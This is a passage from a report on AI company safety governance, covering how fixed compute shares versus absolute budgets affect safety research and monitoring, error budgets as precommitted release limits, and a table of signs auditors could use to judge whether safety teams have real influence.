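| Experiments on the company's newest model | 2 units each | 10 units each | 5 experiments, then 2 |
| Monitoring and testing that need 6 percent of all compute | 6 units | 30 units | All of the work with 4 units left over, then two-thirds of it |

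The absolute amount matters for research that costs the same however large the company becomes. Someone studying why small models lie has twice as much money in the second year, and better software may let them do more with it. The share matters for work that grows with the company. The cost of OpenAI's monitoring, for example, rises with the amount of work it covers. The rest of the company has also grown from 90 units to 480, so it is probably producing more models and incidents for the safety team to examine.

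A promise of a fixed share therefore suits monitoring and testing better than it suits basic research, which may have no good use for five times as many chips. The example also shows how safety work can fall behind without any cuts. Managers at this company could truthfully announce that they had doubled the safety team's compute, even though the team could no longer finish a third of its checks that year.

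### Signs that a safety team has backing

Spending figures don't measure a safety team's influence over important decisions. Kroll and colleagues argue that an organization must not only let people raise concerns but also agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive. Their example is the "error budget" that large internet companies use. If a company promises to keep a service running 99.9 percent of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once failures have used up those minutes, engineers can hold back new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can usually overrule them, but the company discourages this, for instance by requiring a written review afterward.

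The method works partly because failures drive customers away, so executives have their own reasons to accept the limit. It applies less well to catastrophic risks, where no amount of failure is acceptable. But an AI company could still decide in advance which test results would stop a release.

Outsiders, or auditors with access to a company's records, could look for several signs of backing:

| Observation | Why it would count | How it could mislead |
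|---|---|---|
| The company delayed a release because safety staff asked for time | It gave up something it wanted | The model may not have been ready anyway, and companies are more likely to announce delays than refusals |
| Managers refused few requests for compute or time | Safety staff got what they needed | Staff may have stopped asking for things they expected managers to refuse |
| A safety official blocked a launch and kept the job | The authority worked against people with more power | A famous or very senior official may get away with more than others could |
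| The company obeyed a stopping rule it had written earlier | Safety staff did not have to win the argument again | The company may have set the limit too high, or may rewrite it before the next release |
| Testers had the final model for a period fixed in advance | The launch date did not eat into their time | They may have looked only for dangers they already knew about |
| Few safety researchers resigned | They may believe that managers listen to them | They may be staying for the pay or shares, or because they think leaving would make things worse |

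Appointing an official critic is a weaker sign than any of these. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a person assigned to argue the other side had little effect when others saw the dissent as a formality.

Auditors should also be careful when interpreting a low number of refusals or objections, as the inspectors' nearly spotless records at Kennedy showed. To avoid misreading such a number, an auditor at an AI company could choose several past releases at random and privately ask the safety staff what they had wanted before each one, including anything they never put in writing. The auditor should also interview contractors and people who have left, whom NASA's 2004 survey missed.
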